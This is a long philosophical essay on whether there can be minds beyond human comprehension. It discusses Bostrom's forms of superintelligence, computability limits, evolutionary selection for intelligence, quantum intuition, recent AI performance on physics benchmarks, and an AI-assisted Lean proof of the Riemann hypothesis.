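# Whether There Can Be Minds Beyond Human Comprehension

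## What it would mean for an intelligence to be beyond human comprehension

A mind beyond human comprehension could have thoughts that no human could follow, however long they tried. It might be an alien, a distant descendant of ours or a machine. Whether such a mind is possible is a philosophical question that draws on evolutionary biology and the theory of computation. Some people expect that it is. Others hold that humans crossed a threshold long ago, and that minds past it differ only in how fast they think, how much they remember and what they know.

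The astronomer Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, made a comparison that people on both sides have used. In an interview for Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010), he observed that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory and suggested that parts of reality may likewise lie beyond human brains. He argued that our brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah, so there is no particular reason why they should be equipped to understand the deepest levels of reality, and he found it remarkable that people understand as much as they do. In an essay for the New Statesman (2010), he changed the example to a chimpanzee that can't understand Einstein, and guessed that people would reach their limits with very complex systems, above all our own brains, sooner than with the nature of space and time. *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014) repeats the comparison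 with Euclidean geometry as the thing other primates can't learn, and there Rees admitted that he was taking a risk in making the claim.

Strictly, the comparison is about reality, and a conclusion about superior minds requires a further step. If no possible mind could grasp some feature of the world, humans would have a limit, but no other mind could exceed it. Rees took that step in 2014 by suggesting that comprehending some aspects of reality would require a post-human intellect.

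A chimpanzee can't discover quantum theory, check a calculation in it, state it or see why it is true. A person faced with the ideas of a superior mind might fail at one of these tasks but manage the others.

### Discovering, checking, stating, grasping

A recent mathematical proof shows how much the four can differ. The Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture, is that a certain function (the zeta function) equals zero only at points on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. How evenly the prime numbers are spread depends on whether it is true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans have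 ever written, instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step of an argument.

Mathematicians had failed for 167 years to discover a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Failing to discover something is the mildest kind of failure, and nearly everyone shares it. Millions of teenagers learn calculus, though very few people could have invented it. Claude also had human help. Alpöge spent months guiding it, according to the press coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

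The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. They had to establish that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several separately written checking programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. No human read those declarations, but people checked the proof in the sense that they understood what the checkers do and had good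 grounds to trust them.

Philosophers call the ability to state a true theory of something, whether or not it makes intuitive sense, representational access. Any number theorist can state the hypothesis in a sentence, but the argument for it is harder to state. The Lean files, which anyone can download, are in one sense a complete statement of the argument, but when the proof came out there was no statement in terms that a mathematician would use. Rubinstein began to write one with the help of several AI models. In his 265-page draft of November 22, he derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which he proves outright in the draft.

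That leaves intuitive understanding, or grasping why something is true, where people had made the least progress. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were, and the Riemann proof came last. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. Until recently, people had little reason to separate proving a result from understanding it, because a person who produced a proof nearly always had some grasp of why it worked. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were only ever a proxy for human understanding, and that the proxy loses its value once machines can produce proofs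 without that understanding.

When people argue about minds beyond human comprehension, they mostly mean that we could not grasp such a mind's ideas, and sometimes that we could not state them. If we were only unable to discover an alien's physics ourselves, the alien could teach it to us.

### In principle and in practice

An idea is comprehensible in principle if a human could understand it given unlimited time, patience and writing materials. It is comprehensible in practice if a human, or a group of humans with tools, could understand it within realistic lifetimes and resources. Much of the disagreement about superior minds comes from one side using the first standard and the other using the second.

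The Riemann proof shows how far apart the standards can be and how the practical one can change. Someone who read a line of Lean every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day, would need about sixteen years to read 17 million lines. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, which would take less than four weeks to read at the same pace. These figures don't estimate how long understanding would take, since compact lines are presumably slower to read and someone can read a line without understanding it. The length of the first version was therefore a poor measure of how deep the ideas were. Alpöge had suspected this, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him betting that most of the first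 version was unnecessary.

Whether a mind is beyond human comprehension also depends on who is trying to comprehend it. Human working memory holds about four or five items at a time, and few people could follow even a textbook proof of moderate length without paper. If the standard were a single brain with no aids, most of modern science would already be beyond human comprehension. People with writing, computers, universities and a few centuries can understand much more, and they can also divide the work. Torres reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. That is probably more than any one specialist knows, though the profession as a whole knows it.

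A definition of human comprehension that allows any tool is too generous. It implies that a person who owns a superintelligent machine understands whatever the machine understands, which makes the claim that humans can comprehend everything trivially true. The question is only meaningful if people must do the understanding themselves, even if they use tools to store information, calculate and check results.

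### Differences in kind and Bostrom's three forms

Two minds differ in kind if extra time, memory or information would not close the gap between them. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. As a test for a difference in kind, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. If it would not, extra speed does not close the gap between the dog's mind and ours.

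Eventual understanding would refute a claimed difference in kind, but continued failure to understand can't quite prove one. If mathematicians come to grasp the Riemann proof after ten years of work, the gap was one of degree, however it felt in November 2026. If they are still baffled after a hundred years, they might yet understand it after another century.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms that a greatly superior intelligence could take.

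A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

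Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He concedes that this notion is murky, since nobody has experience of intelligence above the top of the human range, so he explains it by comparison with other animals. The quality of its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He also notes that some people lack one specific talent though their minds otherwise work normally, such as those born unable to recognise simple tunes. This suggests there could be talents that every human lacks.

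Only quality superintelligence raises the question of comprehension in principle. The thoughts of a speed superintelligence are human thoughts, one after another, and a person with enough time could retrace them. A day's output from the million-fold version would take a thousand years to work through, which is hopeless in practice and no obstacle in principle. MegaEarth's discoveries would each come from some human-sized intellect, who could explain them to another. (Bostrom does allow that a collective might become so tightly integrated that it turns into a single mind of higher quality.)

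Even so, Bostrom claims only that a quality superintelligence could solve problems that are "for all practical purposes" beyond the direct reach of the other two forms. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* define it as a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't in practice. Neither wording implies that the gap would remain given unlimited time. Bostrom adds that these problems would tend to have many interdependent parts and no solution steps that anyone could verify independently. The Riemann proof is therefore a poor example, at least as far as checking goes, because anyone can independently verify each step of a Lean proof. A strategy or a work of art that succeeds only as a whole would be a better example.

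### Where computers differ in kind

In the theory of computation, machines can differ in kind, but there is also an upper limit on what any of them can compute. People who deny that any mind could be superior in kind to ours often base their argument on this limit.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads a string of symbols from left to right. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads, and its final state determines whether it accepts the string. No finite automaton can accept exactly those strings, of any length, that have as many a's as b's. Suppose an automaton with three states is given four separate inputs: no a's, one a, two a's and three a's. Because it has only three states, at least two of the inputs must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are "a" and "aaa", and a b is then added to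 each. The automaton should accept "ab" and reject "aaab", but it was in the same state before reading the b, so it ends in the same state and either accepts both strings or rejects both. The argument works for any number of states. An automaton with a thousand states can handle longer strings, but it eventually fails in the same way.

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape on which it can write, erase and move back and forth. It can do the task easily by crossing out one a, then one b, and going back to repeat the process. If the a's and b's run out together, it accepts the string. Simpler machines can do this too, but some Turing machines can also read a description of any other Turing machine from their tape and imitate it. Such a machine is called universal because, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation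 that any other computer can. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is limited.

Every general-purpose computer design proposed since the universal Turing machine, including quantum computers, computes exactly the same functions, although some designs are much faster at certain jobs. The Church–Turing thesis states that no step-by-step procedure can compute anything beyond these functions. No one has proved it, but almost everyone in the field accepts it. Theorists have defined more powerful machines on paper, such as one with an infallible oracle that reports whether any given program will ever stop, but nobody knows how to build one.

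A Turing machine differs from a finite automaton in having unlimited memory. A human brain has a finite number of states, so on its own it is strictly a finite automaton, but a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the rules of any Turing machine by hand. If a superior mind is a computer of any ordinary kind, then a patient enough person could carry out every step of its thinking. The same person could apply a Lean checker's rules line by line to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and end up certain that the hypothesis is true, with no idea why. The two camps disagree about how worrying this lack of understanding is.

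### Who holds what

Four positions cover most of the debate.

- Some possible minds are superior to ours in kind. Vinge thought so, though he said it was hard to describe what one would be like, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued for it at length. Rees regards it as a serious possibility.
- People can understand anything that can be understood at all, and other minds could only be quicker or better informed. The physicist David Deutsch, the novelist Greg Egan and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have each defended a version of this.
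- Some truths are closed to the human mind, whether or not any other mind could reach them. The philosopher Colin McGinn is the best-known defender, and people who agree with him go by the name of mysterians.
- The question is badly put, or nothing practical hangs on it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry presses the first complaint in *Has human evolution reached its peak for cognitive understanding?*, where he asks whether scientific ingenuity and invention can carry people past the limits that mysterians describe. The second complaint is that a thought which would take humanity a billion years to follow is out of reach either way, and someone who has to deal with the mind that had it gains little from knowing that the gap is only one of degree.

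## Whether stronger selection would produce minds that find quantum mechanics obvious

If our brains are bad at fundamental physics because they evolved on the savannah, as Rees suggested, then a brain with a different history might be good at it. One argument for superior minds starts from this thought. A species that had gone through stronger selection for intelligence might find quantum mechanics as obvious as we find it that a dropped cup will fall. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place, but most of its parts are in print, many of them in Yudkowsky's essays. Put together, they come to roughly this:

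1. What feels obvious to a mind depends on the process that shaped it.
2. Evolution shaped human minds to deal with medium-sized objects moving at moderate speeds.
3. Stronger selection, or selection for abstract reasoning, could produce minds that find quantum theory plain.
4. So the difficulty of quantum theory is a fact about us and not about the subject.

Yudkowsky states the first two premises in *Think Like Reality*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He writes that evolution gave people a visual system that tracks lasting objects in three dimensions because chasing tigers required it. In his view, people are weird for expecting the world to consist of little billiard balls, and quantum physics is not. He treats an intuition as a kind of model, which is at fault if it keeps failing to predict the facts.

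The third premise is harder to find in print. In a story on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a world where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 and people work out the structure of a message from the stars almost at once. A page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, allows that aliens with our level of technology might be better or worse than us at abstract mathematics (*Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*). Neither text mentions a species that finds quantum mechanics obvious.

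### What is hard about quantum theory

A half-silvered mirror lets half of the light through and reflects the rest. Suppose an experimenter sends photons, one at a time, at such a mirror. Two routes lead away from it, and ordinary mirrors bring them back together at a second half-silvered mirror, with a detector on each side. If the experimenter blocks one route, half of the photons hit the block and each detector registers a quarter of the total. If both routes are open and the same length, one detector registers every photon and the other registers none, even though photons reached it when one route was blocked. Most people would expect each detector to register half.

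A short rule predicts this. Physicists assign each route a number called an amplitude, which can be negative (and in general is a complex number). They add the amplitudes of all the routes to a detector, then square the size of the total to get the probability. Each route here has an amplitude of size 1/2, so one route alone gives a probability of 1/4. With both routes open, the total for the first detector is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which gives a probability of 1, and the total for the second is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.

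A ten-year-old could do this sum, but people lack any feeling for why the world should work that way. This is good evidence for the argument's conclusion, at least for the basic rules.

A mind that found the rules of quantum mechanics obvious would still struggle to foresee what 300 interacting particles would do, unless it found a shortcut or was itself a quantum computer. A full description of ten particles, each with two possible states, takes 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, amplitudes. For 300 particles it takes about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In mathematics, too, there is no upper limit on how long a theorem's shortest proof can be, so every possible mind will find some provable theorems hard.

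### Newtonian motion isn't obvious either

Many people don't find even Newton's laws obvious, though evolution might be expected to have given them good intuitions about medium-sized objects. For a 1980 paper in *Science*, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked university students to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of a curved tube lying flat. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways after it leaves the tube. Over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, had serious misconceptions on problems like this, and many of them drew the ball continuing to curve. McCloskey also asked students where a ball would land if someone dropped it while walking. The ball keeps moving forward as it falls, but about half of the students thought it would fall straight down, and fewer than half gave the right answer.

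People judge motion much better when they can watch it. In 1985 Mary Kaiser, Dennis Proffitt and a colleague showed people animations of balls leaving curved tubes, and even those who had drawn the path wrong tended to pick the straight path as the natural one. So evolution, or a childhood of throwing things, seems to have given people some knowledge of motion that they can use to recognise natural movement and catch balls, but not to state a law.

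This makes the second premise seem too strong. Our ancestors handled moving objects for millions of years, yet humans didn't work out the laws of motion until Newton. It also creates a problem for the third premise. A species that evolved among quantum effects might react to them skillfully without understanding quantum theory, just as a goalkeeper can save shots without understanding mechanics. The species would need to be good at abstract thought to find the theory obvious.

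### Moravec on abstract thought

The roboticist Hans Moravec concluded in *The Universal Robot* that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting "in an absolute sense", which is a reason to think that abstract thought could come much more easily to other minds than it does to us. In the early 1970s, AI researchers attached cameras and arms to computers that could reason roughly as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. About twenty years later, computers could play grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, but robots could barely move the pieces.

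Perception only seems easy, Moravec argued, because survival has depended on it for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at it. Rational thought of the kind used in chess may be less than 100,000 years old. The parts of the brain that do it aren't well organised, and until there were computers, people had nothing to compare themselves with that would show how bad they were at it. William Shanks took several years to calculate pi by hand to 707 digits, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec reckoned that an average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception.

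In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) explained why paperwork is such a strain. People recognise written symbols with the faculties their ancestors used to identify berries, and they learn to multiply the way their ancestors learned village recipes. But a gatherer benefited from noticing everything around him, while a clerk has to ignore the smell of the ink and the noise down the hall. The work is hard mainly because the clerk must suppress so much other thinking. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator had nothing to suppress, and a few cogwheels were enough for it to add better than a person can.

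Arithmetic is very different from coming up with a new idea, though. Moravec wrote that creative work depends more on deep, unconscious processes than on explicit procedure, and that people use their ability to see shapes to find geometric proofs. If discovering quantum mechanics was creative work of this kind, it drew on the old and well-organised parts of the brain. His argument would then better explain why people are slow at using the theory than why they were slow to discover it.

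His sense of what is easy in absolute terms was also fallible. In 2000 he expected reasoning programs to continue to lack verbal common sense for decades. Large language models now have a great deal of it, although they work very differently from the hand-built programs he had in mind.

### Stronger selection and differently aimed selection

The third premise covers both stronger selection for the same qualities and selection for different ones. If hominids had competed harder at hunting, talking and politics, they might have become better at physics as a by-product, which is presumably how we became able to do physics at all. Selection for physics ability itself ought to produce good physicists much more easily.

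Yudkowsky's own remarks mostly concern the aim of selection. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* reports his view that if humans were fully general thinkers, we would be as good at coding as at throwing or running. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the same point with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A crude estimate of the brain's computing power is 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. The chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 played far better than Kasparov using 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a three-millionth as many. Kasparov's ancestors were not chess players, so he could not use most of his brain's computing power for chess. Yudkowsky suspects that scientists, even at their most insightful, likewise use their brains less efficiently than "a mind designed to do science" would.

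It is hard to see what in nature would supply the new aim, because quantum effects average out at the scale of animals. A creature that believes in billiard balls catches as much food as one that believes in amplitudes. In a Physics Forums thread, *Did our brains evolve to understand quantum mechanics?*, participants discuss a claim like Rees's by the physicist Lawrence Krauss. One suggestion is that brains could adapt to quantum theory if understanding it helped people survive. As far as anybody knows, understanding it has not yet helped anyone have more children. A species that finds the theory obvious would more plausibly come from deliberate breeding or engineering, or from very strong selection for general intelligence.

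Both kinds of selection have drawbacks. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Bigger brains make birth more dangerous and need longer connections, which delay signals. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* raises the possibility that thermodynamics limits neuron-based intelligence in all animals. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian found the question interesting and told the magazine that he had never seen it discussed, even in science fiction. Such a limit would not apply to minds that aren't based on neurons.

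Selection can also do only so much in one generation. Breeders use the equation R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, h² is the heritability of the trait (roughly, the share of its variation that parents pass on through their genes), and R is how far the children exceed the old average. If heritability is 0.5 and the parents score 20 points above average, their children will average 10 points above it. A breeder can repeat this for many generations, but selection uses up the existing variation, and after that progress depends on new mutations.

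Natural selection spreads new mutations slowly. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage s, so that they leave 1 + s times as many offspring as average. Yudkowsky quotes the standard formulas, which give the mutation a chance of about 2s of ever spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading, which would take about 770 generations, or around 19,000 years in humans. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to more than half a million years.

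Selection can spread many independent mutations at once, but not mutations that depend on each other. If gene B is useful only to animals that have gene A, selection can't favour B much until A is common. Stronger selection speeds up each step, but the steps must still happen in order, and a new mental faculty might need many of them.

Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* proposes a more drastic limit. It argues that once a species has language, natural selection no longer acts on further intelligence, so human-type intelligence is the most that the universe can ever produce. That conclusion is much too strong. Even if natural selection stops increasing intelligence above some level, a breeder or an engineer can still select for higher intelligence.

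### What hominid evolution suggests

If each further gain in intelligence requires ten times as much selection as the last, humans may already be close to the practical limit. Yudkowsky argues that the evolution of our ancestors shows no sign of such steeply diminishing returns. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. On a chart of brain size against time, the line is either straight or curves moderately upwards.

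He also argues from the lack of competitors. If full grammar was far harder to evolve than protolanguage, which has words but hardly any grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage while our ancestors were slowly acquiring grammar. They didn't. Millions of species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of all the others. Humans do have such a lead in intelligence, which is surprising if further gains get rapidly harder to evolve.

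An obvious reply is that selection for brains became much more intense. The more our ancestors did with their brains, the more competition between them depended on having better ones. If the pressure rose a thousandfold, then the fast progress of the last two million years came from an enormous amount of selection, and the returns to selection could have been falling all along.

Yudkowsky accepts that selection pressure probably rose, but points to anatomy. A thousandfold increase might have produced a brain full of new organs, yet the human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. Laid flat, a human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimpanzee's would cover one, according to *The Emergence of Intelligence* in Scientific American. He doesn't take this as proof that selection was weak, because a few hundred thousand generations leave little time for mutations that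 must spread one after another. His main reply is based on the formula for how mutations spread. If each new mutation had brought only a tiny benefit, hardly any would have spread, and there would have been little evolution. He admits an exception where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. A small gain in intelligence then brings a large gain in offspring, so judging by the speed of evolution would overestimate how much cleverer each mutation made its bearers.

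This is a reasonable argument that returns hadn't collapsed by the time humans appeared, but it is a weaker guide to minds above ours. *The Emergence of Intelligence* argues that brain size only partly explains intelligence and that the refinement of some specialisation, such as the one for language, matters more. If language was a single lucky step, the steep part of the curve came from that step, and there may not be another like it. Human brains also haven't grown noticeably in the last hundred thousand years. Perhaps the added danger of birth and need for food came to offset the benefits of larger brains, but we could infer little from that about minds that don't have to be born or fed. At best, the record measures returns in survival and reproduction, and nobody knows how those translate into an intuition for quantum amplitudes.

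### From obvious to them to closed to us

Suppose all this works and a species that finds quantum theory obvious is possible. Some people then conclude that other minds could have ideas we can never understand. The Substack essay *Can something be literally impossible to understand?* begins with a future AI that sees the answers to our most baffling problems as easily as we see that a door needs a push, then suggests that such an AI might have ideas "permanently and fundamentally beyond human comprehension".

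The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and quantum mechanics is a poor example to support it with, because humans worked it out with brains that evolved on the savannah. Max Planck took the first step in 1900, and by 1926 Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger had produced the two standard forms of the theory. Thousands of undergraduates now learn it every year. If its premises are right, the selection argument shows only that the other species would see immediately what took our best physicists a quarter of a century to work out and still takes each student years of training to learn.

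*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) calls people "epistemic pessimists" if they infer from our humble evolutionary origins that parts of the universe will remain beyond us forever. Quantum theory counts against a simple version of that inference, since our origins didn't prepare us for it and we discovered it anyway. But it can't refute pessimism altogether, because a list of the difficult theories humans have found leaves out any they couldn't find.

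A defender of superior minds can still argue from the difference in learning time. If children of the other species start where our doctoral students finish, its adults could spend their careers on theories built several layers above quantum mechanics. Each layer might take us decades to learn. With enough layers, a theory would take a human more than a lifetime to learn, and so would be beyond any individual human's comprehension in practice, though not in principle.

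Writers also disagree about whether physicists already find quantum mechanics intuitive. In a conversation with David Attenborough, the biologist Richard Dawkins said that physics seems to have gone beyond what human intuition can understand. He found this unsurprising because humans evolved to understand "things that move at a medium pace at a medium scale". Emanuel Derman, who trained as a physicist before going into finance, called the remark fallacious. He replied that people learn everything they know about electrons through detectors with human-sized pointers, and that evolution determined what we react to, which is different from what we can understand. He thinks people have an amazing intuition for electrons and electromagnetic fields at distances below 10<sup>-12</sup> cm, and understand them better than anyone understands anything else. He cited lasers, PET scans, electron microscopes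 and quantum computers as results.

Derman is right that physicists learn more than how to calculate. An experienced one can often guess the answer before calculating it, and people could hardly have invented the laser by manipulating symbols they didn't understand. But working devices are better evidence of representational access than of a grasp of why the theory is true. Physicists still disagree on that point. In a 2025 *Nature* survey that asked more than 1,100 of them how they interpret quantum mechanics as a description of reality, the most popular answer, the Copenhagen interpretation, got only 36%. Since no interpretation had majority support, the theory's meaning does not seem obvious even to experts.

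Yudkowsky thinks people can go further. In another essay on Read the Sequences, he sets readers the goal of becoming completely at home in a quantum universe, "like a native", although he concedes in *Think Like Reality* that nobody can force the feeling. If he is right, humans can close even the gap in intuition with time and effort, so it isn't a difference in kind.

### AI models and theoretical physics

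AI models now provide the first comparison with human physicists, though an imperfect one. Developers repeatedly adjust a model to perform better, which is a form of selection pressure. Unlike human ancestors, who evolved while hunting on the savannah, current models are selected largely for their performance on mathematics, code and scientific text.

In October 2026, a group of theoretical physicists published *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems with checkable answers. They let AI agents search the literature and write programs, as a physicist would. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of the problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The model also found errors in some of the human solutions, so several answers the physicists had first marked wrong turned out to be right.

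This result is consistent with Moravec's view. For a few dollars, a machine can do calculations that take a highly trained person most of a day. Much of the labour in theoretical physics therefore seems to come from the way our brains are built.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model finds quantum mechanics obvious. Something is obvious to a mind if the mind sees it without working it out, and a final answer doesn't show how much work came before it. On another 2026 benchmark, *FrontierPhysics*, which covers whole research tasks, GPT-6 Astra on its highest setting averaged 108 steps, 194 tool uses and 1.7 hours. Long calculations don't prove that the theory isn't obvious to the model, because a physicist who has worked with it for forty years also needs a day for a hard problem.

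Comparing a model's scores across subjects is slightly more informative. If quantum theory is especially hard only for minds like ours, a model shouldn't do especially badly on it. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in reproducing and extending theoretical physics, lists scores by subfield. On its "Discover" tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36 out of 39 in quantum physics and 30 out of 31 in astrophysics. The weaker Qwen3.7-Max scored 35 out of 39 in quantum physics but only 10 out of 31 in astrophysics. This is weak evidence, because each group has just seven tasks and nobody matched the groups for difficulty, but it fits the idea that quantum theory is especially strange only to humans.

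However, all these models learned quantum mechanics from people, through textbooks and a century of argument about what the textbooks mean. *TheoPhysEval* discusses why agents that solve problems so well had not yet led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics. The selection argument is about a mind that would find the theory natural without our help. To test it, someone would have to train a model on nothing written after 1900, give it the puzzling experimental results of the next 25 years, and see how long it took to arrive at amplitudes.

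## Whether human achievements impress only because the standard is low

We admire Newton and Einstein because they did what hardly anyone else could have done, but we are only comparing them with other people. If all humans are bad at science, the best human scientist might still be bad at it. Physicists took about 25 years to get from Planck's first step to quantum mechanics, and we have no other species to compare that with.

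*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello, because Einstein did physics with a brain that had evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. But calling the human standard low requires showing that a much higher one is possible.

### The first species clever enough

In *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Bostrom (2014) suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, we fill that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it.

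The argument depends on timing. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, and their intelligence presumably rose gradually over hundreds of thousands of generations. People began farming about 12,000 years ago and landed on the Moon fewer than 500 generations later, too few for evolution to have changed the brain much. If civilisation starts almost as soon as a species is clever enough, the first species to start one will be only just clever enough. If less intelligence had been enough, some earlier ancestor would have started one.

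This assumes that brainpower was the last thing missing. Bostrom's essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which predates his book of the same title, calls it arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. The archaeological evidence doesn't fit a strict version of that claim. Human brains had stopped growing long before farming began, and UNLV's *No, Human Brain Did Not Shrink 3,000 Years Ago* reports an analysis that found no change in their size in 30,000 years. People also invented farming separately in ten or more places within a few thousand years, including Mexico and the Fertile Crescent in the Middle East. The sea had already cut the Americas off from Asia, so a new mutation for intelligence could not have spread to all these places. The change in climate at the end of the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago, could have affected them all.

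Reay (2012), in *How minimal is our intelligence?*, argues that climate and crops determined when the first cities appeared. A city needs food that it can store through bad years, and farmers in the Fertile Crescent had an unusually wide choice of grains and good weather for growing them. But nobody built a city during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. According to Reay, people then still had to live near African lakes and rivers because they depended on fish for a fatty acid that the brain needs, until a new gene about 80,000 years ago let them make it from other food. This is hard to reconcile with fossils from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel, which show that modern humans lived on the edge of the Fertile Crescent roughly 100,000 years ago.

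Culture may have caused the delay instead. If knowledge grows faster when more people share it, progress would be extremely slow at first and then speed up, even if nobody's brain changed. The neurobiologist William Calvin concluded that major technology came more than 100,000 years after the human brain reached its present size. A letter in Times Higher Education criticises him for taking technology as a sign of innate intelligence when it might reflect cultural learning.

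The evidence on population size is mixed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reviews research that found more complex tools in larger populations in Oceania. Other researchers found that music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and some theorists think the connections between people matter more than the number of people.

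If climate or culture determined exactly when civilisation began, Bostrom's argument is weaker but not defeated. Modern humans appeared roughly 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, which is only 3 or 4% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Even if they were able to start a civilisation from the beginning and lacked only the right climate or culture, they still did so soon after becoming able to, by evolutionary standards. The argument would be weaker still if Neanderthals or *Homo erectus* could also have started one under the right conditions, because then our ancestors would have passed the minimum ability needed long ago.

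A larger gap in the argument is that we could be barely clever enough to start a civilisation and still be close to the limit of how clever any mind can be. The timing gives us no reason to think we are near that limit, but it doesn't rule it out.

### How many observations a discovery needs

The theory of evidence provides a standard that doesn't depend on any species. One bit is the evidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose that exactly one of a million equally plausible hypotheses is true. The best possible observation rules out half of them, whichever way it turns out:

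| Observations | Hypotheses left (about) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 977 |
| 19 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 |

Twenty questions are enough because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, slightly more than a million. One way to choose them is to number the hypotheses, write each number as twenty binary digits, and ask about one digit at a time.

Real observations are rarely so informative. If a scientist is already 90% sure how each one will turn out, each yields just under half a bit on average, so she would need more than 40. Repeating an observation whose result she already knows for certain yields no information. Still, scientists usually collect far more than 40 observations.

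Yudkowsky (2007), in *Einstein's Arrogance*, points out that hunches are subject to the same limit. Nobody can reliably pick out one hypothesis in a million with 19 bits of evidence, even unconsciously. Picking one out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. A test that each false hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing would still leave about a hundred candidates. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out general relativity, his theory of gravity, when he first thought of it. He thinks there are too many possible theories for a lucky guess to explain Einstein's success, especially as Einstein succeeded several times.

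In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky explains where that evidence came from. Einstein thought that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, and later extended this idea to acceleration. He then looked for the simplest equations that had this property and agreed with the rest of physics. According to Yudkowsky, Einstein was using the other laws of physics as data, since he had learned from them what a law of physics tends to look like. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists spend decades adding unexplained corrections to Newton's theory, some of them to match the readings of atomic clocks on aeroplanes, until somebody notices that one simple set of equations covers them all.

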